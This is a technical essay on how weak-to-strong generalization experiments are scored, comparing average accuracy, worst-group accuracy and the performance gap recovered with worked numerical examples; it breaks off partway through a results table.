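# Worst-group accuracy and average accuracy as measures of weak-to-strong success

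## The weak-to-strong experiment, its subgroups and its scores

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs in machine learning when a capable model, trained on a less capable model's answers, becomes more accurate than that model. Researchers study it because they expect people to have trouble judging the outputs of future AI systems. Developers steer today's language models largely by having people rate the models' outputs, which works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI asked what happens when people no longer can, for instance when a model writes a million lines of very complicated code. Nobody could test that case directly, so they built an analogy with a small model in place of the human.

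Researchers usually summarize a weak-to-strong experiment with one number, either average accuracy on a test set or a ratio of such averages. That number can rise while accuracy falls on a small group of test examples. This group may be the one that matters most, the examples on which a convenient cue points to the wrong answer. Researchers studying image and text classifiers met the same problem some years earlier and responded by scoring each group separately and looking at the lowest score, called worst-group accuracy. The question is how much this measure changes the conclusion of a weak-to-strong experiment.

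### Three models and one ratio

The experiment needs a task with known answers and two pretrained models, one small and one large, which have already learned from a large body of general data. Burns and colleagues then fine-tune both models, which means they continue the training on a smaller dataset for the task.

1. **The weak supervisor.** The researchers fine-tune the small model on true labels. For the language tasks, they split each dataset in half, keeping related examples (two questions about one passage, say) on the same side. They trained the supervisor on the first half and had it predict the answers for the second. These predictions are the weak labels, or pseudolabels. For training, the team kept them as probabilities instead of rounding them to a yes or a no.
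2. **The strong student.** They fine-tune the large model on the weak labels. No true label enters its training, and even the decision when to stop training rested on agreement with held-out weak labels.
3. **The strong ceiling.** They fine-tune the same large model on true labels. Its accuracy stands in for everything the large model knows about the task.

The researchers then test all three models on the same examples and score them against true labels. This is possible only because the experiment simulates a task beyond human ability. On a real task of that kind, nobody would have true labels, so there would be no ceiling either.

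The difference between the student's accuracy and the supervisor's on the same test examples is the weak-to-strong gain. To compare tasks of different difficulty, Burns and colleagues divide that gain by the largest gain they could have hoped for, and call the result the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A_{\text{student}} - A_{\text{supervisor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{supervisor}}}$$

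Here $A$ is accuracy on the test set. Suppose the supervisor scores 70%, the student 76% and the ceiling 82%. The student gains 6 points out of a possible 12, so the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the student matched its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it matched the ceiling. The value can fall outside this range. For example, if the ceiling is above the supervisor, a student that scores below its supervisor has a negative PGR. The formula also works on any subset of the test examples, so each group can have its own PGR.

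The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. According to the paper's introduction, a GPT-4 student with a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks with plain fine-tuning. For the smallest supervisor with the largest student, the median over 22 language datasets was about 25%.

Adding an auxiliary confidence loss to the training objective raised the median for that same pairing to nearly 80%. This term rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradict the weak labels. Training with it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning when the student was small, and on some datasets it helped little or lowered accuracy.

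The results were weaker on reward modelling and chess puzzles. In reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, plain fine-tuning recovered roughly 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero for the smallest supervisors and could pass 40% when supervisor and student were close in size.

These figures describe models from 2023 and are now mostly of historical interest, but how they were calculated still matters for scoring. Each headline figure for language tasks is a typical value over datasets, and the value for each dataset is a ratio of averages over test examples. An error pattern that affects one example in twenty is therefore unlikely to show up in the headline figure.

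### Groups, and a classifier that uses only the background

A spurious attribute is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. The standard text example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the crowdsourced training data, contradictions often contain a word such as "never" or "nobody". A model that treats these words as a sign of contradiction can do well on average, but it will fail on contradictions that contain no negation.

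Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, turned this observation into a rule for grouping examples. Each group contains the examples that share one combination of true label and spurious attribute. The inference task has six groups, since there are three labels and a negation word is either present or absent. The smallest group, entailed sentences with a negation word, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

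For images they built a dataset, Waterbirds, in which the spurious attribute is under the experimenter's control. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The label is the kind of bird (waterbird or landbird), and the attribute is the background (water or land). In the training data 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Liu, Dong and Lei (2026), in *Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen Under Spurious Correlations?*, brought the dataset into weak-to-strong research, with this training set:

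| Group | Training images | Share of the set | Label the background suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | Right |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | Wrong |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | Wrong |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | Right |

The majority groups are the two in which the background suggests the right label, and the minority groups are the other two. Waterbirds on water therefore count as a majority group, although they make up less than a quarter of the images. The minority groups contain 240 of the 4,795 images, or 5.0%. A weak-to-strong experiment has three minority shares, because the supervisor's labelled data, the student's unlabelled data and the test data can each have a different mix. Liu and colleagues varied the first two independently.

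A classifier that uses only the background labels an image "waterbird" whenever it detects water and "landbird" whenever it detects land. On the mix of images in the table, it is right on 4,555 of 4,795, or 95.0%. Liu and colleagues test on a set with 451 images in each group, where it would be right on 902 of 1,804, or 50%. It is wrong on every waterbird on land and every landbird on water.

Those results combine one classifier's four group accuracies in three different ways. Let $a_g$ be the accuracy on group $g$, $n_g$ the number of test examples in that group, $n$ the total number of test examples, and $m$ the number of groups.

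- **Natural-mix average:** $\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\, a_g$. Each group counts in proportion to its size. This is plain accuracy over a test set that has the same mix as the data.
- **Group-balanced accuracy:** $\frac{1}{m}\sum_g a_g$. Each group counts equally, however rare it is.
- **Worst-group accuracy:** $\min_g a_g$. Only the group with the lowest accuracy counts.

Two more crude classifiers help to show how the scores differ. One always answers "landbird", and the other tosses a coin.

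| Classifier | Natural-mix average | Group-balanced accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the background | 95.0% | 50% | 0% |
| Always answers "landbird" | 76.8% | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin (expected score) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Group-balanced accuracy is the same for the coin, the background rule and the constant answer. Worst-group accuracy ranks the coin first and ties the other two, which is odd for choosing a usable classifier but sensible for checking whether some kind of image is always misclassified. Only the natural-mix average separates the background rule from the constant answer, but it is also the score least sensitive to the minority groups. If those groups make up 5% of the images, a 20-point fall in their accuracy lowers the average by one point, and a rise of slightly more than one point in majority-group accuracy cancels it.

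"Average accuracy" can mean either of the first two scores. In the Waterbirds test set of Sagawa and colleagues, each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so that they can measure the rare groups properly. For their average, they weight the group accuracies by each group's share of the skewed training set, which gives a natural-mix average. Liu and colleagues use the same phrase for accuracy on their test set with four equal groups, which is group-balanced accuracy. The background-only classifier would have an average accuracy of 95% by the first convention and 50% by the second.

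### Where worst-group accuracy came from

Worst-group accuracy grew out of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), a branch of machine learning and operations research. Ordinary training minimizes a model's average loss on data like the training data. DRO minimizes the loss under the worst distribution in a set of distributions that the model might meet after training. A common choice of set was every distribution within a certain distance of the training distribution, but when that distance is large, the resulting models guard against implausible cases. Hu and colleagues in 2018, working on shifts in label frequencies, and Oren and colleagues in 2019, working on shifts between data sources, used groups to define the set instead. Sagawa and colleagues then applied this group version to large neural networks and to spurious attributes.

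Their set contains every mixture of the groups: half waterbirds on land and half landbirds on land, for example, or any other proportions. This choice makes the worst case easy to find. Accuracy on a mixture is a weighted average of the group accuracies, and a weighted average cannot be lower than its lowest term. It equals the lowest term when the mixture consists of that one group. So, with $q_g$ for the weight of group $g$ in the test mix,

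$$\min_{q} \sum_g q_g\, a_g = \min_g a_g .$$

Sagawa and colleagues make the argument for loss, taking the maximum over groups instead of the minimum used for accuracy. With either measure, performance on any test mix of the groups is at least as good as performance on the worst group, which seems to me the strongest reason for using the worst-group score.

Someone who does not know how often waterbirds will appear on land after deployment can still rely on worst-group accuracy as a lower bound on average accuracy, and this is probably the strongest reason for using it.

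Worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy only for mixtures of the chosen groups, so it doesn't cover a bird photographed indoors. It also depends on choosing the right groups, which Sagawa and colleagues did from prior knowledge of the cue. If the data after deployment will have the same mix of groups as the training data, average accuracy on that mix is the better estimate of how often the model will be wrong.

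Worst-group accuracy caught on because of the size of the gap it exposed. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image model to tell blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs, where gender was the spurious attribute. Average test accuracy was 94.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. Worst-group accuracy was also far below average on Waterbirds. On the training images, the same models were at least 99.9% accurate even in the worst group, so neither training accuracy nor average test accuracy revealed the problem. Fairness was also a concern, since in some datasets the rare group is a group of people.

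The definition has stayed stable since. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) still uses the minimum test accuracy over all combinations of attribute and label. It targets test data where the correlation between attribute and label is weaker than in training, or reversed.

### Balanced classes and an unknown bias

Burns and colleagues guarded against one kind of skew, unequal class sizes. They turned all 22 language datasets into yes-or-no problems, and where one class made up more than 55% of a dataset, they randomly dropped examples of that class until the two were equal. Their test sets also have equal classes, so guessing scores 50% and a model gains no advantage by always giving the same answer.

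Balancing the classes does not stop a classifier from relying on a spurious attribute. The Waterbirds training set has 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds. If landbirds are dropped at random until 1,113 remain, about 1,057 of those will be on land and about 56 on water. A classifier that always answers "landbird" then scores 50%, but one that uses only the background still scores 95%, because only 5% of the birds are on the mismatched background, as before.

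The procedure can even do harm, since it cuts the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024), LaBonte, Hill and colleagues found that balancing classes by discarding data can greatly reduce accuracy on minority groups within the larger class, using Waterbirds as an example. They do not reject class balancing in general, because it often raises worst-group accuracy without group labels, though by less than methods that target the groups directly. We don't know whether it helped or hurt in the 22 language datasets, because class-balanced accuracy cannot show this.

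Burns and colleagues connected their setting to this literature, writing that weak labels are biased by the weak model's lack of capability. Most work on biased training data, including group DRO, assumes that the researcher knows the bias and can name the groups it harms. They described their setting as a particularly difficult debiasing problem because the bias is unknown. They also expected easily learned systematic errors to cause trouble, because a student could learn them along with the task. A supervisor that used only the background would be the extreme case. All 240 of its errors on the Waterbirds training mix would be in the minority groups, and a student could reproduce them all with a single rule.

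The researchers had no named groups, so they split the test examples by whether the supervisor had answered correctly. On the examples that the supervisor got wrong, larger students agreed with it less often than smaller students did, which is encouraging. But this split matches one into majority and minority groups only if the supervisor is wrong on every minority example and right on every majority example. A real supervisor also makes ordinary mistakes on majority examples, and a student that corrects many of those can agree with fewer of the supervisor's errors while still following the background on the rest.

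## Computing the performance gap recovered for each group

A researcher who has group labels for the test set can compute the performance gap recovered (PGR) for each group without training new models. The group PGRs can differ greatly from the overall PGR because some groups have much more weight in the overall PGR than others.

### Overall PGR as a weighted mean

Let $W_g$, $S_g$ and $C_g$ be the accuracies of the weak supervisor, the strong student and the strong ceiling on group $g$, and let $p_g$ be the group's share of the test set. Each model's overall accuracy is the sum of its group accuracies multiplied by these shares, so the overall PGR is

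$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\sum_g p_g\,(S_g - W_g)}{\sum_g p_g\,(C_g - W_g)} .$$

The PGR of a single group is $\text{PGR}_g = (S_g - W_g)/(C_g - W_g)$. The student's gain on that group, $S_g - W_g$, therefore equals the group PGR times the gap $C_g - W_g$. Putting this product into the numerator gives

$$\text{PGR} = \sum_g v_g\,\text{PGR}_g, \qquad v_g = \frac{p_g\,(C_g - W_g)}{\sum_h p_h\,(C_h - W_h)} .$$

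The weights $v_g$ add up to 1, so overall PGR is a weighted mean of the group PGRs. A group's weight is its share of the test set times the gap between ceiling and supervisor accuracy on that group, divided by the sum of these products over all groups. A small group can have a large weight if the supervisor does badly on it and the ceiling does well.

Example A has two groups, with accuracies in percent:

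| Example A | Share of test set | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Group PGR | Weight in overall PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 95% | 95 | 98 | 98 | 100% | 59% |
| Minority | 5% | 40 | 30 | 80 | −25% | 41% |
| All examples | 100% | 92.25 | 94.6 | 97.1 | 48% | |

Counting mistakes makes the weights easier to understand. Suppose the test set has 2,000 examples, 1,900 in the majority and 100 in the minority. The supervisor makes 95 mistakes on the majority and 60 on the minority, while the ceiling makes 38 and 20. The ceiling therefore removes 57 majority mistakes and 40 minority mistakes, for a total of 97. The minority's weight is 40/97, or 41%, although it has only 5% of the examples. The student also removes 57 majority mistakes but adds 10 on the minority, for a net reduction of 47 out of a possible 97, or 48%.

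The problem is much less visible in average accuracy. The student scores 94.6%, which is 2.35 points above the supervisor and 2.5 points below the ceiling, and most readers would consider that a success with a little room for improvement. The PGR of 48% should make them more suspicious, since the student still makes about half of the mistakes that the large model could have avoided.

Average accuracy does not show which examples a student gets wrong, however. A second student that recovers 48% of the gap in both groups scores about 96.5% on the majority and 59.4% on the minority, which gives it the same 94.6% overall accuracy as the student in Example A. Their PGR is also the same, but the student in Example A gets 70 of the 100 minority examples wrong, while the second student gets about 41 wrong.

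Once the supervisor and the ceiling are fixed, PGR is the student's average accuracy on a different scale, so both measures rank students in the same order. The minority's heavy weight in PGR therefore does not help in choosing between two students. PGR is more useful than average accuracy for judging one student against what was possible.

Overall PGR can also be positive when the student fails completely on one group. If the student in Example A had been wrong on every minority example, it would have added 40 minority mistakes and removed 57 majority ones. That is a net improvement of 17 out of 97, so its overall PGR would still be 17.5%.

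If the ceiling beats the supervisor in every group, all the weights are positive, and the overall PGR lies between the lowest and highest group PGRs. A negative overall PGR then means that the student did worse than its supervisor in at least one group, while a positive one means only that it did better in at least one.

The formula holds for any way of dividing up the test set, including by difficulty. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) trained Llama2-70b, Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model, on smaller models' solutions to competition mathematics problems. They first selected the solutions more likely to be right, then trained the student to prefer solutions it judged correct over ones it judged wrong. Their test set, from the MATH benchmark, has 500 problems on five levels of difficulty, with 262 on the two hardest. On those two levels the student beat the strong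 ceiling, so its PGR there was above 100%. Overall it solved between 15% and 17% of the problems, depending on the supervisor, compared with a ceiling of 17.8% calculated from their figures. The student must therefore have fallen short of the ceiling on the easier levels, which an overall PGR below 100% would not show.

The weights depend on the supervisor and the ceiling but not on the student. Two training methods with the same supervisor and ceiling have the same weights, so any difference in their overall PGR comes from the students. A supervisor that relies more on the spurious attribute does worse on the minority groups, which widens their gap and raises their weight. The weights also depend on the shares $p_g$, so the six group accuracies in Example A would produce a different overall PGR on a test set with a different mix of groups.

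### Three quantities that go by the name of worst-group PGR

It is natural to look for a version of PGR that is to the ordinary one what worst-group accuracy is to average accuracy. At least three calculations fit that description, and they can disagree about whether the student improved at all. Example B has three groups:

| Example B | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Student's gain | Group PGR |
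|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 40 | 65 | 80 | +25 | 62.5% |
| Group 2 | 70 | 55 | 85 | −15 | −100% |
| Group 3 | 95 | 97 | 98 | +2 | 67% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 40 | 55 | 80 | +15 | 37.5% |

- **PGR from worst-group accuracies** takes each model's worst-group accuracy and puts the three numbers into the formula. The supervisor's is 40, the student's 55 and the ceiling's 80, so the result is 15/40, or 37.5%.
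- **PGR of one fixed group** follows the same examples through all three models. A researcher who picks group 1, because the supervisor did worst on it, gets 25/40, or 62.5%.
- **The lowest group PGR** is the smallest number in the last column for any single group. It belongs to group 2 and is −100%.

Group 1 is the worst group for the supervisor and the ceiling, but group 2 is the worst for the student. The 15-point rise in worst-group accuracy, from 40 to 55, therefore compares two different groups. Group 1 gained 25 points and group 2 lost 15. Someone who sees only the worst-group figures will probably think that group 1 improved by 15 points and miss the decline in group 2.

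Worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy for any mixture of the groups, and the PGR calculated from it measures how much of the possible rise in that bound the student achieved. This PGR suits someone who cares about the final model's guaranteed accuracy, whichever group sets it. The PGR of a fixed group suits someone who already knows which examples matter, such as contradictions without a negation word. Researchers should choose between the two before seeing the results, because otherwise they could report whichever group's PGR looks best.

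The lowest group PGR is the only one of the three that is negative whenever some group with a positive gap gets worse. It is also the easiest to misread, because it doesn't reflect how many points the group lost. In Example B, if the student had scored 92 on group 3, it would have lost 3 points on a gap of 3, for a group PGR of −100%. Group 2 has the same PGR but lost five times as many points.

If the ceiling beats the supervisor in every group and the lowest group PGR is some value $r$ between 0 and 1, then PGR from worst-group accuracies is at least $r$. Every $S_g$ is at least $(1-r)W_g + rC_g$, which is at least $(1-r)\min_h W_h + r\min_h C_h$. The student's worst-group accuracy is therefore at least this last amount, which gives the bound. PGR from worst-group accuracies can also exceed the PGR of every group, even when the student does no worse than the supervisor in any group. For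 example, if a supervisor scores 40 and 50 on two groups, the ceiling 80 and 60, and the student 60 and 55, the student recovers half of the gap in each group. The worst-group accuracies are 40 for the supervisor, 55 for the student and 60 for the ceiling, which give a PGR of 15/20, or 75%.

The same ambiguity affects the plain gain, which leaves out the ceiling. Liu and colleagues report this gain for both average and worst-group accuracy. The worst-group gain is a difference between two minima, as in the last row of Example B, and the two models may have different worst groups.

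Their mathematical theory adds a fourth candidate. It has one majority and one minority, and it measures the minority's risk by setting the minority share of the test data to 1. In the image experiments, they match worst-group accuracy to this setting. But the minority in their Waterbirds test set consists of two groups of equal size, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. If a model gets 50% of the first group right and 80% of the second, its accuracy on the whole minority is 65%, while its worst-group accuracy is at most 50%. The two numbers agree only if both minority groups have the same accuracy and neither majority group is worse. The mismatch may matter little for their purpose, which is to find out whether the gain rises or falls as the training mix changes. But anyone who wants to check the predicted size of the gain against the measured size would have to use the same accuracy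 measure for both.

### When the ratio breaks down

PGR divides by the gap between ceiling and supervisor accuracy, so the smaller the gap, the more a small change in accuracy changes PGR. When the gap is zero, PGR is undefined.

When the supervisor and the ceiling have similar accuracy, a small change in the student's accuracy can change PGR greatly. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (Guo and Yang, 2024) reports an example on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Mistral-7B supervised Llama3-8B, a model of almost the same size. The supervisor solved 11.6% of the problems and the ceiling 12.6%. The student trained on all the weak labels solved 9.2%, which is 2.4 points below the supervisor, so its PGR was −243%. A student trained only on the half of the data where the supervisor's answers were most consistent solved 10.5%, for a PGR of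 −107%. A gain of 1.3 points in accuracy therefore raised PGR by about 137 points.

On a set of moral judgements, they found that a Llama2-7B supervisor scored 79.0%, its Llama2-13B student 67.2% and the ceiling 84.2%. That PGR is −225%, slightly better than the −243% on GSM8K, although the student scored 11.8 points below its supervisor, compared with 2.4 on GSM8K.

Comparisons between supervisors suffer from the same problem even when every gap is large. Yang and colleagues also trained Llama2-70b on GSM8K with three different supervisors. In the table, plain fine-tuning means training on all the weak solutions, and the gaps follow from the accuracies and PGRs they report:

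| Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Gain in points | Gap to the ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 25.2% | 29.0% | 3.9 | 46.8 | 8.3% |
| Llama2-7b | 33.8% | 42.4% | 8.6 | 38.1 | 22.5% |
| Mistral-7b | 59.5% | 61.3% | 1.8 | 12.4 | 14.6% |

The student gained more than twice as many points under Gemma-2b as under Mistral-7b, but its PGR was little more than half as high under Gemma-2b. Both rankings are valid because the gain in points measures how far the student surpassed its supervisor, while PGR measures how close it came to its potential. Yang and colleagues decided that the variations in PGR across supervisors "do not provide meaningful insights" and used accuracy in their main results.

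On MATH, with Gemma-2b as supervisor, their student solved 10.0% of the problems after plain fine-tuning, and the supervisor solved 11.6%. The test set has 500 problems, so the student solved 50, the supervisor 58, and the ceiling model about 89. The student therefore fell eight problems short of the supervisor, and dividing that by the 31-problem gap between supervisor and ceiling gives a PGR of −26%. The eight-problem difference could be partly chance, so the failure may be less serious than −26% suggests, and a ratio of two small counts makes the result look more exact than it is.

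Guo and Yang treat PGR as invalid when the supervisor beats the ceiling, and print a dash instead of a value. This happened on two of their four datasets when Mistral-7B supervised Llama3-8B. The supervisor scored 89.4% against the ceiling's 89.1% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, and 89.4% against 86.5% on the moral judgements.

The dash is a sensible choice because the formula still produces a number, but with the wrong sign. On the moral judgements, the student scored 66.9%, which is 22.5 points below its supervisor. Dividing −22.5 by the gap of −2.9 gives a PGR of about +776%. On HellaSwag, the student trained on the filtered data scored 90.0%, better than both the supervisor and the ceiling, yet the formula gives −200%. A script that averages PGR over many tasks will include such values unless it checks the sign of the gap.

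Burns and colleagues mention that some of their datasets show inverse scaling, where larger models do worse even when trained on true labels. On such a dataset, the ceiling may be lower than a smaller supervisor's performance, or so close to it that PGR is useless.

Both problems are more likely within groups than on a whole test set. In a majority group, the spurious attribute gives the supervisor the right answer, so its accuracy there may already be near 100%. In Example A the majority gap is only 3 points, so a one-point change in accuracy changes group PGR by 33 points. The classifier that uses only the background is the extreme case. No ceiling can beat it on the majority groups of Waterbirds, and a ceiling that makes even one mistake there has a negative gap.

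If the gap over the whole test set is positive, a group with a negative gap has a negative weight in the overall PGR. The overall PGR can then fall outside the range of the group PGRs. Suppose a supervisor relies heavily on the cue and scores 99% on the majority and 20% on the minority, with the same 95-to-5 mix as in Example A, while the ceiling scores 97% and 80%. The ceiling is two points worse on the majority but 60 points better on the minority, and most people would call it the better model. The products of share and gap are −1.9 and 3.0, which add up to 1.1, so the weights are about −173% and 273%.

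A student that matches the ceiling on the majority (97%) and the supervisor on the minority (20%) has group PGRs of 100% and 0%, but an overall PGR of −173%. The overall PGR is correctly negative, since the student's overall accuracy is 93.15% and the supervisor's is 95.05%. The majority PGR is 100% even though the student is two points less accurate than the supervisor on that group, because the ceiling is also two points less accurate. When the ceiling is less accurate than the supervisor on a group, only the raw accuracies are safe to interpret.

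If a group's gap is exactly zero, its PGR is undefined and its weight is zero, so the weighted sum of group PGRs leaves it out. But its examples still count in the overall numerator. Suppose the supervisor and the ceiling both score 98% on a group and the student scores 90%. The 8-point drop lowers the overall PGR, but a table of group PGRs would have an empty cell for that group.

### Medians over many tasks

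Papers on weak-to-strong generalization often combine the PGRs from several tasks. Burns and colleagues take the median over their 22 language datasets. In their analysis of how far students overfit to the weak labels, they take a single median over all datasets and all supervisor-student pairs.

The median of 22 values is the midpoint between the eleventh and twelfth, so the ten lowest can be arbitrarily low without changing it. A student could do worse than its supervisor on ten of 22 datasets and still have a median PGR of 80%, just as a student can do worse on a minority group and still have a good average. The analogy is imperfect, because the size of a failure has at least a small effect on an average but none on the median.

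The confidence loss raises the median from about 25% to nearly 80%, but this doesn't mean that any particular dataset rose by 55 points. The datasets nearest the middle may be different before and after, just as the worst group in Example B is different for the supervisor and the student.

Burns and colleagues plot the accuracies for all 22 datasets and report that the confidence loss dramatically improved most of them. Nothing suggests that they had ten failures. But for confidentiality, they replaced the dataset names in the plots with numbers in a random order, so a reader can see that the method did badly on some dataset but can't tell whether it tests moral judgement or reading comprehension.

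A later paper, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026), names its tasks and shows what a median can leave out. In it, GPT-2 supervises Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on three of the same datasets: SciQ (science questions), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and CosmosQA (commonsense questions about a passage). The paper's method trains the student on its own answers to questions that a classifier predicts it can answer correctly, and on adjusted weak labels for the rest.

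| PGR by training method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 46.0% | 3.9% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| With the confidence loss | 61.0% | −10.8% | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| Selective method | 64.8% | 14.9% | 35.2% | 35.2% |

The confidence loss raised the median by 6 points, but on BoolQ, one of the three tasks, it lowered the student's accuracy from 65.9%, slightly above the supervisor's 64.9%, to 62.2%. Someone who saw only the medians would conclude that the confidence loss was an improvement and miss this drop. The selective method also has a better median, and it did better on every task.

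The failure on BoolQ seems to depend partly on the supervisor. When Lang and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with the stronger Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, the confidence loss raised the PGR on BoolQ from 17.6% to 32.9%. This is a reason to list results by task and supervisor, since a median over both could hide the one combination that failed.

Taking the mean instead of the median would bring back the problem with small gaps. In Guo and Yang's experiments with Mistral-7B as supervisor and Llama3-8B as student, plain fine-tuning had a valid PGR on two datasets: 31% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and −243% on GSM8K. The mean is −106%, although accuracy changed by only +0.9 and −2.4 points, because the gap on GSM8K was tiny. A good reason to use the median over many tasks is that a single extreme value cannot distort it. But the median also ignores how bad the bad results are, so it treats an extreme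 value caused by a one-point gap the same as a task on which the student really did collapse.

A median over datasets also aggregates the results again, after the averaging within each dataset. If all 22 datasets had the accuracies of Example A, every dataset's PGR would be 48%, and so would the median. A full list of the 22 PGRs would look consistent, even though the student had lost 10 points on the minority group in every dataset.

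## Choosing the test mix and the comparison models

Example A gives six accuracies, one for each model on each group. These accuracies don't depend on the share of minority examples in the test set, but average accuracy and PGR do. PGR also depends on which model serves as the ceiling. Researchers choose both the test mix and the ceiling, sometimes without comment, and either choice can change the conclusion about a student.

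### The same models on different test mixes

The student in Example A is 3 points better than its supervisor on the majority and 10 points worse on the minority. If $m$ is the minority share of the test data, its average gain in points is

$$3(1-m) - 10m = 3 - 13m .$$

The gain reaches zero at $m = 3/13$, or about 23%, and is negative above that. The ceiling is 3 points better than the supervisor on the majority and 40 points better on the minority, so the gap is $3 + 37m$ and

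$$\text{PGR}(m) = \frac{3 - 13m}{3 + 37m} .$$

| Minority share of test data | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Gain in points | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 | +3.0 | 100% |
| 1% | 94.5 | 97.3 | 97.8 | +2.9 | 85% |
| 5% | 92.3 | 94.6 | 97.1 | +2.4 | 48% |
| 10% | 89.5 | 91.2 | 96.2 | +1.7 | 25% |
| 23% | 82.3 | 82.3 | 93.8 | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 67.5 | 64.0 | 89.0 | −3.5 | −16% |
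| 100% | 40.0 | 30.0 | 80.0 | −10.0 | −25% |

The models are the same in every row, but the student looks moderately successful with a 5% minority share and worse than its supervisor with equal shares.

A student that gains $G$ points over its supervisor on the majority and loses $L$ points on the minority has the same average accuracy as the supervisor when the minority share is $G/(G+L)$. The supervisor in Example A is right on 95% of the majority, so no student can gain more than 5 points there. Any student that loses 10 points on the minority therefore has lower average accuracy than the supervisor once the minority share passes one third.

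PGR changes fastest when the minority share is small, as it tends to be in natural test sets. If two researchers test these same models on natural samples with minority shares of 3% and 5%, they will get PGRs of 64% and 48%, although the gains are almost the same, at 2.6 and 2.4 points. When the groups are nearly equal in size, another percentage point of minority examples changes PGR by only about 0.3 points. Two published PGRs can therefore differ partly because their test mixes differ in ways neither paper mentions.

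This is harder to notice because "average accuracy" is computed in two ways. The student in Example A gains 2.4 points on the natural-mix average used by Sagawa and colleagues but loses 3.5 points on the group-balanced average used by Liu and colleagues.

Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, avoid the problem by calling the group-balanced score "mean group accuracy". But they also use "average worst-group accuracy" to mean worst-group accuracy averaged over several datasets.

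The convention also affects how often average and worst-group scores agree. A group-balanced average on Waterbirds gives the minority groups half the weight, so it's more likely to move in the same direction as the worst-group score. In Example A, the natural-mix average rises while the group-balanced score and the minority's accuracy both fall. Agreement with the worst-group score is therefore weaker evidence for the average as people usually understand it when the average tested is group-balanced.

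"Natural mix" can be ambiguous in a weak-to-strong experiment, since the supervisor's labelled data and the student's unlabelled data may have different minority shares. If those shares are 5% and 30%, the group accuracies in Example A give a PGR of 48% when weighted by the supervisor's mix and −6% when weighted by the student's. A researcher who has the group accuracies can compute both without rerunning any model.

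### When the test data are new to the supervisor

A change in the proportions of familiar groups is a fairly mild shift. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) studied a harsher one, in which the supervisor must label a kind of data it never saw in training. Their human example is a radiologist who misreads scans from an unfamiliar machine.

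The supervisor trained on true labels from a source dataset, then labelled data from a different distribution. The student trained on those labels, and the ceiling model trained on true labels for the same data. All three models were tested on held-out examples from the new distribution, so only the supervisor was tested on a different distribution from the one it trained on.

The main demonstration used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet pictures degraded by 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier, and the student was a ResNet50 that had learned from unlabelled images. The PGR was 74% on undamaged pictures but negative on 11 of the 19 corruptions, meaning the student did worse than its supervisor on those 11.

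The count of 11 negative PGRs needs some care because Jeon and colleagues averaged the PGRs from two versions of the experiment. With the original AlexNet, 6 of the 19 were negative, and with its final layer retrained, 14 were. Three of the 11 negative averages are within half a percentage point of zero. The losses in accuracy are also small. The largest in the retrained version was on glass blur, where the supervisor scored 9.6%, the student 7.8% and the ceiling 31.8%. That loss is less than two points, though it is almost a fifth of the supervisor's accuracy.

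The stronger finding is that the gains almost disappeared. Only two corruptions, changes in colour saturation and in brightness, had an average PGR above 10%. They raise the mean over all 19 corruptions to about 3%, but the median is slightly below zero. Weak supervision did not help under most corruptions, though someone who saw only the mean would conclude that it still helped a little.

The PGRs are so close to zero partly because the accuracy gap between the ceiling and the supervisor is large. The ceiling, unlike the supervisor, learned from true labels on the damaged pictures, so the gap was often more than 30 points. Because PGR divides by this gap, a one-point loss in the student's accuracy lowers PGR by only about three points.

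Jeon and colleagues found much the same with three datasets of real photographs and scans. AlexNet was again the supervisor, and the student was a larger pretrained image model, DINO ViT-B/8. The second-to-last column shows results for their remedy, RAVEN, with three supervisors. They averaged PGR over ten runs, so their values differ slightly from the PGR calculated from the mean accuracies.

| Dataset | What is new to the supervisor | Supervisor | Student, plain training | Student, RAVEN | Ceiling |
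|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (wildlife photographs) | Camera locations | 43.8% | 46.8% (PGR 4%) | 52.8% (PGR 16%) | 94.8% |
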